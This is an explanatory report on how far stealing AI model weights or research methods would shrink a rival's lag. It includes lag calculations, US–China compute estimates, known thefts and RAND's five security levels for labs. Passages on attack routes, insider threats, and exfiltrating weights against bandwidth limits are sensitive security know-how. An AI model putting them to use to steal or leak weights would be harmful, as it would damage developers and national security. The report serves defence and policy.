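# Theft of AI Model Weights and Research Secrets: How Far It Closes a Rival's Gap

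## What makes up a lead in AI and what can be stolen from it

Theft of AI secrets is espionage in which a company or state takes trained models, or the unpublished research behind them, from a developer that is ahead of it. Discussion centers on China and the United States because American companies build the strongest models and Chinese companies are their nearest rivals, but the same reasoning applies to any leader and follower. How far theft can narrow a lead depends on what the lead consists of. A spy can copy the part stored in computer files, but the rest consists of data centers and what the staff know.

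### How developers build a frontier model

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behavior depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called model weights, which the developer adjusts during training. The developer starts with random weights, feeds the model text, code and images, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve later predictions. Next, in post-training, the developer gives the model examples of good answers and sets it problems whose solutions a computer can check, reinforcing whatever behavior led to a correct solution. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, whether or not the public can use it.

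A lead in AI takes compute, data, methods and skilled people. Analysts measure compute, or computing power, in arithmetic operations or in chips of a given type. Developers use training compute to produce a model and inference compute to run it, and the amount of inference compute limits how many copies can work at once. AI labs spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far smaller budgets, also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

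Staff use the experiments to work out how to design the network, which data to mix and in what proportions, and how to keep a training run across many thousands of chips from going wrong. They write some of this down, but some remains tacit knowledge, meaning skill that documents do not convey, such as judging which irregularities in a training run will pass and which will ruin it.

Compute is probably the most important of these inputs. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, says that talent, data and algorithmic advances are each "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". Anthropic has an interest in arguing this, because it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls on chips. But Epoch AI also concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably cannot make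 up for having a tenth as much.

### What a thief can take

The most obvious target is the weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each make a file of about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies the file has a finished model, as capable as the original was that day, and can run it on any suitable hardware. The file does not improve with time or include the procedure that produced it. Some developers, including several Chinese companies, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private.

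Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Someone who steals them still needs chips, data and months of training to produce a model. But the secrets can remain useful, because they apply to later models too.

A rival can also copy part of a model's behavior without breaking in, by training its own model on the other model's outputs. This is called distillation, and the rival only needs to be able to query the stronger model and keep the answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude. Distillation doesn't give the rival the original's weights or the methods behind them, and how much it helps is disputed.

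A thief can copy a stolen file onto as many machines as they own, but nobody can copy a chip or a power plant. Smuggling adds only the chips that cross the border, so even a large diversion is a one-time addition to a rival's stock of chips. In one such case, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, describes how Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about three million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, with computing power equal to roughly a million Nvidia H100 chips.

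### Three ways to measure a lead

The most common measure of a lead is lag, the time since the leader reached the follower's current capability. Lag is hard to measure exactly. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers launch models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score seldom equals any score the leader has posted. Suppose a follower's new model scores 150 in December, and the leader's models scored 148 in January and 153 in June. The lag is eleven months if counted from the leader's January model and six if counted from its June model. A straight line between the leader's two scores reaches 150 in March, which gives a lag of nine months, and scaling01 prefers this kind of interpolation.

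Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. It measures hardware and research on one scale, so a developer whose methods are twice as efficient gets the same effective compute from half the operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. R1 came close to o1 on some tests. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek made up for most of a tenfold shortage of operations through efficiency, at least on those tests. A gap in effective compute can also be measured in time. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold a year, a rival with one tenth as much would be a year behind.

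Another measure of a lead is how many copies of a model each side can run, which depends on how many chips it has and how much chip capacity each copy uses. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could build through 2027 and how many AI agents (running copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) those chips could run. The estimate is tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones.

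These measures can differ widely. Suppose a leader has a million chips and a follower has 100,000 of the same type. Each uses 50,000 chips for three months to train one flagship model, with equally good methods, and the two models are equally capable. The lag is zero, and the models embody the same effective compute. But training took 5% of the leader's chips and half of the follower's. During those three months the leader had 950,000 chips free for experiments and customers and the follower had 50,000, a ratio of 19 to 1. After training, if each chip can run ten copies of the model, the leader can run ten million copies and the follower one million.

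RAND applied the same logic to the United States and China. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with far less compute in total can still concentrate enough on a single project to match one of them. But with roughly ten times the compute, the United States could field about ten times as many "AI employees". The commentary also forecast that Chinese models would probably draw level during 2025. By the two most careful series of measurements they did not, but the argument about copies does not depend on that forecast. A follower that steals the leader's best weights cuts its lag as soon as it can run them, but it has no more chips to run them on than before.

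### How far behind Chinese models are

The longer series is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one score. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. It used a method from school examinations, in which each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI fitted these abilities to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight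 to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and then compared the trend lines of the best American and Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times as good as DeepSeek V4's.

On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the same model looked only about two months behind. CAISI's eight-month figure deserves more trust, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing results and included private tasks that no developer could have prepared for. Some caution is still warranted, since CAISI is part of one of the two rival governments.

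Other publications report that the gap has almost closed. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford University's AI Index as finding it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. A gap of a few percent and a lag of eight months can both describe the same pair of models, because some tests are too easy to separate them. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a university-run mathematics contest. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

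A revised test can therefore lower a model's ranking sharply even if the model has not changed. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) describes such a case in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, drawn from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the old version. In late October the firm added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private tests. By early December the model ranked twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. 祁 thinks the revision is fair because long, independent work now distinguishes the best models.

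The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were an average of four months behind in general capability in the first part of 2026. The best of them at hacking, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu (now Z.ai), was six to seven months behind on that skill in October, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in British and American tests of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

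Recent overall estimates of the gap are similar. In November 2026, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Six to nine months is a reasonable working figure for released models at the end of 2026, and the gap may be growing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, had suggested by the spring that it was "actually widening".

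### How far apart the two countries are in compute

The compute gap is wider, and estimates of it vary more because they measure different things. Comparing companies, Epoch AI found in April 2026 that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI had spent even more. MiniMax and Zhipu are only part of the Chinese industry, which also includes much bigger companies such as Alibaba.

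Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported from chip import data that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had landed in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one, the same as Wang's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, so where chips land is an imperfect guide to who uses them.

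The gap in new production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. China's existing stock compares better because it includes chips that Nvidia sold there legally, smuggled chips and the dies from TSMC. If those sources were cut off, the ratio between the two stocks would gradually approach the production ratio. The gap between individual sites is of a similar order of magnitude. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, use satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

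None of these ratios translates exactly into copies. Bogaart and colleagues note that newer chips can improve much more at running models than in raw speed, so counting operations may understate the lead in copies held by a country with newer chips.

### Models that developers keep back

Estimates of a lead in months are based on models that outsiders can test. CAISI compares only publicly released models, but leading developers have stronger ones in house. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, only to selected partners. If a leader releases each new model three months after building it, a rival eight months behind the released models is eleven months behind the leader's best model, unless the rival also has stronger unreleased models.

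Rivals also cannot distill an unreleased model if they cannot query it, and Epoch AI notes that leading labs could restrict their most powerful models in this way. Stealing the weights would get around that restriction and bring the thief level with the leader's private frontier on the day of the theft, which is further than any published estimate of the gap measures.

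## The argument that theft closes the gap, with a worked calculation

Drawing level on the day of a theft is easier than staying level. To argue that theft closes the gap between a leader and its rival, someone has to accept five premises:

1. The rival can get hold of the leader's weights or algorithmic secrets.
2. Whatever it takes is close to the leader's frontier at the time of the theft.
3. The rival has the chips, data and skilled people to use the stolen material, and can do so soon.
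4. It can steal again once the material goes out of date, or can build on it without further help.
5. The leader does not pull away in the meantime.

If the first premise is false, there is no theft. The other premises can each be true to a greater or lesser degree. For example, a rival that needs a year to get a stolen model running still gains something, but less than one that needs a month.

Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that American AI companies are vulnerable to hacking and to insiders. Toner also warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest only on theft, because Chinese researchers are innovative. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting research secrets (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a thief can use stolen weights without further research but needs enough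 compute, data and engineers to benefit from stolen methods.

### Greenblatt's forecast

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made a strong version of the argument in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* (2025). DeepSeek's new models had persuaded some observers that China was closer to the United States than they had thought. Greenblatt thought this changed little because, if very powerful AI arrives soon, American companies will not have secured their models in time, and China will probably steal both the models and the algorithmic secrets. If DeepSeek led and kept its weights private, Greenblatt would expect the United States to steal them. The two countries would therefore be "roughly equal in short timelines", except in how much compute they have and perhaps in how well they use their AI systems.

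The forecast depends on how capable the models are. Greenblatt expected weak security around models that speed up the labor of AI research tenfold, so a government could easily steal them, though it might not yet treat this as a top priority. Models that outperform the best human experts would be somewhat better protected, but governments would also want them more, and thefts would probably succeed. Greenblatt expected security to hold only for models far beyond human ability.

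That leaves compute, the time a thief needs to adapt a stolen model, and skill in using it. Greenblatt ranked compute first because the stolen AI can help with the other two. So export controls on chips are particularly important, and they need to cover chips for running models as well as for training them.

Greenblatt concedes the compute gap and assumes that powerful AI comes soon, so the forecast is narrower than a claim that theft makes rivals equal. But it implies that a rival's own research hardly affects its lag once it can steal. Greenblatt offered no calculation, but this implication can be checked with simple arithmetic.

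### How fast the leader moves

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the compute language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, an efficiency gain of roughly 3x a year. They also report that training compute for frontier models has grown about 5x a year. Effective compute is the product of compute and efficiency, so the leader's effective compute grows about 15x a year. The RAND report does not estimate what a theft would be worth, but these two rates are enough for a rough estimate.

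Suppose the rival has G times less effective compute than the leader, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g every year. L years ago, the leader had g^L times less than it has today. The rival's lag is the L for which g^L = G, and taking logarithms gives

L = ln G / ln g.

Suppose a rival has one tenth of the leader's training compute and uses year-old methods. The old methods make it 3x less efficient, so it is 10 × 3 = 30x behind. Its lag is ln 30 / ln 15 = 3.40 / 2.71 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months. As a check, 15 months ago the leader had about 7.5x less compute than today and its methods were about 4x less efficient, and 7.5 × 4 is also 30. The lag stays at 15 months as long as the rival's compute and methods improve as fast as the leader's.

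### Stealing the methods

If this rival steals every method the leader has, it removes the factor of 3 but not the factor of 10. Its lag falls by only about a third, to ln 10 / ln 15, or 0.85 years (about 10 months).

Catching up on a year's worth of methods saves only five months because the leader also added chips during that year, and at these growth rates the chips contributed more than the methods did. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that theft of methods "could compress years of AI progress". In this calculation, a theft would save two years only if the rival's methods were almost five years behind the leader's.

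The rival also has to train a model before it benefits. Epoch AI argues that even a company that could instantly reproduce a competitor's innovations would need a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the leader would gain ground. With three months of such gains, the rival's new model would start out about 11 months behind instead of 10.

The saving can last, however. A rival that improves the stolen methods as fast as the leader improves its own will stay 10 months behind without stealing anything more. It can then reduce the lag further only by getting more compute. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) lists espionage as one of three ways in which China tries to overcome its shortage of computing power, along with distillation and getting more compute by smuggling chips, making them at home or using foreign hardware remotely. In the formula, the savings from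 espionage and extra compute add up, so if the rival steals all the methods and also halves the compute gap to 5x, its lag falls to about 7 months.

### Stealing the weights

Stolen weights are a finished model, so a rival that copies them gets the benefit of the leader's training compute. If the rival copies the leader's newest model and needs d months to get it running, its lag drops from 15 months to d when it starts using the model. The lag then grows by a month each month until it is back to 15 months, when the rival's own models overtake the stolen one. If d is two months, the rival goes from 30x behind in effective compute to about 1.6x behind, and 13 months later it is back where it would have been without the theft.

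To stay close, the rival has to keep stealing. If it takes the newest model every T months, each stolen model is d months old when the rival starts using it and d + T months old when the next one replaces it, so the lag averages d + T/2. With a theft every six months and a delay of two months, the lag ranges from two to eight months and averages five, compared with 15 without theft.

The figures below are the rival's average lag in months under other theft schedules. They account for cases where thefts are so rare or slow that the rival's own models overtake a stolen one.

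| Time between thefts | One month's delay | Two months' delay | Six months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 months | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 12 months | 7 | 8 | 11.6 |
| 24 months | 10.9 | 11.5 | 13.3 |

The average gap, d + T/2, does not depend on how far behind the rival's own models are. Two rivals whose own models are 10 and 15 months behind will both average five months behind if they steal every six months and need two months to start using each stolen model. This supports Greenblatt's view that we can infer little about the eventual gap from the progress of China's own labs, provided that thefts are frequent. The labs' skill still affects d, and Greenblatt noted that a more competitive Chinese industry would probably adapt stolen models faster.

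The result does not hold when thefts are rare or the rival is already close. If the rival's own models are only three months behind, stolen weights that take two months to set up can save it at most one month.

Frequent theft is a strong assumption, and failed attempts lengthen the rival's lag considerably. If the rival tries every six months but each attempt has only a 50% chance of success, its average lag rises from five months to nine. That is worse than the eight months it would get from one reliable theft a year, because several failures in a row leave it using very old models.

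The stolen model may also be out of date already, perhaps because the rival could reach only released models while the leader had a better one in house. If the stolen model is three months old when the rival copies it, the lag ranges from 5 to 11 months and averages 8.

As long as the rival steals weights every six months, stealing methods as well does not improve its best model, because the stolen models never fall more than eight months behind the leader and its own models would be 10 months behind. But if the leader's security improves and the thefts stop, a rival that took only weights drifts back to a lag of 15 months, while one that also took the methods, and can keep improving them, drifts back to 10.

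### Changing the growth rates and the compute gap

The rate at which methods improve is the least certain number in the calculation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. Researchers estimate the rate indirectly. Some pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls, while others fit a statistical model to compute, capability and date. Both approaches rely on few data points, and companies often keep their training compute secret.

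Some of the estimates assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which cannot be right if one of them has secrets worth stealing. Epoch AI says that correcting for this could lower the growth rate estimated in one of its own papers by as much as a factor of nine.

The table below changes one assumption at a time. In the base case, methods improve 3x a year, and the rival uses year-old methods and has a tenth of the leader's compute.

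| Assumption | Lag without theft (months) | Lag after stealing all methods (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 15.1 | 10.2 |
| Methods improve 2x a year | 15.6 | 12.0 |
| Methods improve 10x a year | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| Methods improve 50x a year | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Compute gap is 7x | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Compute gap is 25x | 19.1 | 14.3 |
| Rival's methods are six months old | 12.6 | 10.2 |

Uncertainty about how fast methods improve barely affects the lag without theft, but it greatly affects how much theft shortens that lag. If methods improve 2x a year, stealing all of them saves less than four months. If they improve 10x a year, Epoch AI's best guess, stealing them all halves the lag.

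The 7x compute gap is roughly the ratio of American to Chinese stocks of AI compute, and 25x is the projected ratio of Nvidia's production to Huawei's. If the ratio of stocks ever reached 25x, a rival that had stolen every method would be about as far behind as the base-case rival is without stealing anything.

The last row accounts for ideas that spread without espionage, through published papers, gossip and staff who change jobs. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers built their own within months. If methods normally reach the rival after six months, stealing the rest saves less than three months.

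A theft of "all the methods" must also include knowledge about data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public model designs and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data raised efficiency 12x, while better designs and training techniques raised it 3.7x. If the same proportions held at the frontier, a thief in the base case who copied the model designs but learned nothing about the data would still be more than 13 months behind. Patel and Han caution that better data may matter less for larger models, and that the main benefit of new designs was making very large training runs possible.

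Growth in effective compute may also have sped up. OpenAI has published figures for how well 13 of its base models predict unseen code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This speedup does not translate directly into effective compute, but it suggests that 15x a year may be too low for at least one leading company.

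If effective compute grew faster, a thief who stole on the same schedule would have the same lag in months but a much weaker model relative to the leader's. At 15x growth a year, a five-month-old model is about 3x behind in effective compute. At 250x a year (the table's 50x row combined with 5x growth in chips), it is 10x behind.

### Starting from the measured lag

Fifteen months is about twice the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI has measured for Chinese models. The most likely reason is that the tenfold compute gap describes total budgets, and a follower can put a larger share of its compute into its flagship model. Distillation probably also shortens the lag.

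A lag of eight months, near the middle of recent estimates, corresponds to a gap of about 6x in effective compute. A rival that far behind might have a third of the leader's training compute and methods about eight months old. Stealing all the methods would leave it about five months behind. Stealing weights every six months, with a two-month delay, would also leave it five months behind on average. Either kind of theft would save it three months, whereas the same thefts of weights saved the base-case rival ten.

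If unreleased models are three months ahead of released ones, the same rival is 11 months behind the unreleased models, and regularly stealing their weights would save it six months on average. So three to six months is a more realistic estimate for China at the end of 2026 than the ten months in the base case, which would apply to a follower much further behind.

### If the leader pulls away

All these figures assume that the rival's compute grows as fast as the leader's. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much so far, but sees reasons for it to grow in the near term, including export controls and the very large data centers under construction in the United States. CNAS says China's compute deficit is already growing.

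Suppose the leader's compute grows 5x a year and the rival's only 3x. A tenfold compute gap would then widen to about 28x in two years. If the rival stole all the leader's methods at the start and kept up with every later improvement, its lag would still rise from 10 months to almost 15 over that period. The growing compute gap would cancel nearly everything the rival gained from the theft.

Thefts of weights are less sensitive to this, because each new file is the result of all the compute the leader used to train it. A rival that can keep stealing weights will stay within d + T months of the leader, however fast the leader adds chips, as long as the rival has enough hardware to run the models.

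### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation compares only each side's best model, not how many copies each can run. It also assumes that stolen methods are equally useful to everyone, although some help much only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1x in a small run and 4x in one 100,000 times larger. A thief with less compute may therefore get less than the full 3x from a year's worth of methods, which makes the 10-month figure somewhat optimistic for the thief.

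The calculation also holds the growth rates fixed, but they may come to depend on how much of the research AI does. The schedule of thefts leaves out the leader's response. A leader that discovers one theft will probably make the next one harder, which lengthens T, and it may restrict access to its newest models first, so the thief gets older ones.

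## How well AI developers' secrets are protected

How often a rival can steal depends on how well the leader guards its models and methods. Few thefts of AI secrets are publicly known, and none is known to have brought a country closer to the frontier. But current defenses would probably not stop a capable state that made such a theft a priority.

### Known thefts and intrusions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also notes other breaches at leading AI companies, including one in which intruders got into Microsoft's email systems.

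Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) attributes the first to a financially motivated criminal group. The intruders reached what Fireworks called "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of customers (quoted in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, Claims Journal, 2026). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes the incomplete models as weights. None of these articles mentions a leading developer's flagship model.

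Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft of AI research secrets, which involved no model weights. He copied more than 2,000 confidential pages between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The pages included custom hardware designs and software for training advanced AI, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in their research agenda, *AI Security Priorities*.

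While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer. He was arrested in March 2024.

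In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft counts, each of which carries up to ten years in prison. The judge ruled that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft and did not prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In October, while Ding was appealing, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, as well as the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates.

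The case is better evidence of weak security inside Google than of a Chinese state operation, which it doesn't prove. A disorganized employee copied the company's secrets over eleven months and still had them when he left.

Gekker and colleagues report that North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get American IT jobs, in some cases so they could get into company systems. They warn that ordinary background checks may not keep out capable foreign agents.

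### Why the lack of known cases proves little

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. A company that does notice may keep quiet to protect its reputation, and an intelligence service has no reason to publicize its success. Gekker and colleagues, who consulted more than 20 experts, write that public disclosures cover only a fraction of attacks, particularly attacks on targets as valuable as frontier AI. The experts consistently reported that foreign states were targeting American AI.

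The lack of any public report of a theft is stronger evidence that none has happened if a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 50% chance that some state has already stolen a frontier model's weights. The lack of a report should lower that estimate to 44% if such a theft had a 20% chance of becoming public by now, and to 17% if it had an 80% chance.

Even a company that knows about a break-in may not know what the intruders reached. In its first notice, in early October, Fireworks reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets, as 林 points out. A month later, it disclosed that the intruders had reached some.

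Released Chinese models were roughly six to nine months behind American ones at the end of 2026. If Chinese companies had been regularly stealing the newest American weights and releasing models based on them, the gap would probably be smaller. But a government could run stolen weights in secret, and it would have good reason to, because releasing them might expose the theft.

### Five levels of security for weights

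Because known cases provide so little evidence, it is more useful to ask which attackers a developer could stop. The usual measure comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report divides attackers into five classes by skill, time and money, and defines a security level to match each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Largest operation in this class |
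|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million |
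| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is especially important for competition between countries. The most capable states can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, so a developer at level 3 could lose one model after another. Those states can run only a handful of top-priority operations, so a developer at level 4 would face far fewer serious attempts. The earlier calculation assumed a theft every six months, which is plausible at level 3 but much less so at level 4.

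A state that obtained a leading private model through a $10 million standard operation would also spend far less than the model cost to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Level 5 does not guarantee security either. Systems at the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers they are meant to stop, but level 5 requires only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system would stop most top-priority operations. A developer has to use its weights on many machines every day, while an attacker with a billion dollars and several years needs to find only one way in.

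### Why methods are harder to guard

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels to algorithmic secrets. They consulted 20 experts in AI research, safety, and hardware and software security, mainly through a workshop in May 2025. The experts judged whether each class of attacker could carry out each type of attack, and whether defenses could reduce the risk. The RAND researchers turned these judgments into five-point scores and adjusted the levels based on the gaps between the attack and defense scores.

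The researchers listed 44 attack routes in nine categories, up from 38 in the 2024 study, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was a co-author. Most of the six new routes involve watching, overhearing or talking to people. The scores are expert opinion, and the researchers did not test them by trying to break into any company.

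Weights are easier to guard than research secrets, partly because the files are so large. A developer can keep them on a small number of servers and limit how fast data leaves those servers. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to copy out, which gives the security team time to notice.

A method may take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in the workshop said that even a breakthrough such as the attention mechanism, a central part of the design of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A method can also exist as code, in internal documents and in the memory of everyone who worked on it, so securing one copy leaves the others exposed. Restricting access is difficult because engineers have to know a method to use it. Outsiders can also work out some methods by studying the finished product.

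The experts considered human sources, including employees who reveal something by accident, the most serious threat. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

Developers who secure their methods still need to secure their weights, because a thief can learn some of a model's methods by studying its weights.

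### What developers have achieved

Developers do not publish their security levels, as a speaker noted in *Security*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organization FAR.AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have publicly committed to protecting their weights from criminal groups and insiders, which corresponds to level 3. Others have made no public commitment.

Gekker and colleagues estimated in 2026 that AI labs using their own money could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years, but that level 5 would take at least five years and require government help. These estimates imply that some leading labs had not yet reached level 3.

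Some developers may not even meet level 2 for weights, which requires keeping them only on servers. The FAR.AI speaker said researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, though this was becoming less common. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were more optimistic about the protection of methods, and thought most frontier developers might already have the measures for levels 1 and 2.

Much of this evidence comes from a small group of people. Sella Nevo of RAND co-wrote both sets of security levels and *AI Security Priorities*. Three of Nevo's co-authors on *AI Security Priorities* work at Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs. They disclosed this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Still, there are no published audits that outsiders could use to check the estimates.

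If the estimates are right, developers could not reliably withstand standard operations by leading states before about 2028, or top-priority operations before about 2031. The argument's first premise, that a rival can obtain the leader's secrets, therefore looks sound for a capable and determined state. How often such a state would succeed is much less certain.

### How security slows the leader

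Levels 1 and 2 disrupt research very little. Developers encrypt disks, train staff and share sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At level 3, staff start to notice the restrictions. Developers ban the use of personal devices for research, monitor employees for unusual behavior and divide their secrets into compartments, each with a list of people allowed access.

At level 4, employees have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and go through screening when they leave secure workspaces. They can work remotely only from approved locations and cannot use AI coding assistants that run on outside machines. At level 5, work on the most sensitive methods happens only at secure sites, which may include living quarters, and nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

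That last rule hampers AI research in particular, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. If only one team knows how the company selects its data and only another knows the design of its network, neither can easily find out which data suits which design. Compartments limit the damage one spy can do, but the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, used them extensively and still lost secrets to Soviet spies.

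American security clearances involve checks on finances, foreign contacts, travel and sometimes mental health treatment. Similar vetting at AI labs would delay hiring and could exclude talented people, especially researchers with family abroad.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how much these security measures would slow research, but the earlier growth rates allow a rough calculation. Suppose security slows the leader's research by 20% without affecting its supply of chips. Its methods then improve about 2.4x a year instead of 3x. If the rival keeps up its previous pace, the leader loses about one month of its lead every year. If research slows by half, it loses about two and a half months a year.

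The previous section estimated that regular theft would save China three to six months. Even if the new security stopped theft completely, a 20% slowdown would cancel that benefit in three to six years, and a 50% slowdown in about 15 to 30 months.

### Is top-level protection worth the price?

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach level 5, because AI is becoming part of the American economy, military and critical infrastructure, and because AI models will make weaker attackers more dangerous. Work on the details has begun, and the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, emphasizes the need for data center security that does not sacrifice productivity.

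Companies are unlikely to pay for level 5 by themselves. Gekker and colleagues argue that each additional layer of protection costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. A company that slows its own research also risks falling behind domestic competitors. Gekker and colleagues therefore want the government to share the cost and set the same minimum requirements for every lab. The government could also provide secure sites and counterintelligence support, which companies cannot replicate.

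The experts RAND consulted disagreed about the strictest security measures. Those from traditional cybersecurity questioned the need for soundproofed rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered such measures essential for defending against states. Experts generally agreed that strong security was needed and that some measures would greatly reduce productivity, even when they stressed only one of these points. They disagreed about whether the benefits of those measures justified the lost productivity for a particular organization.

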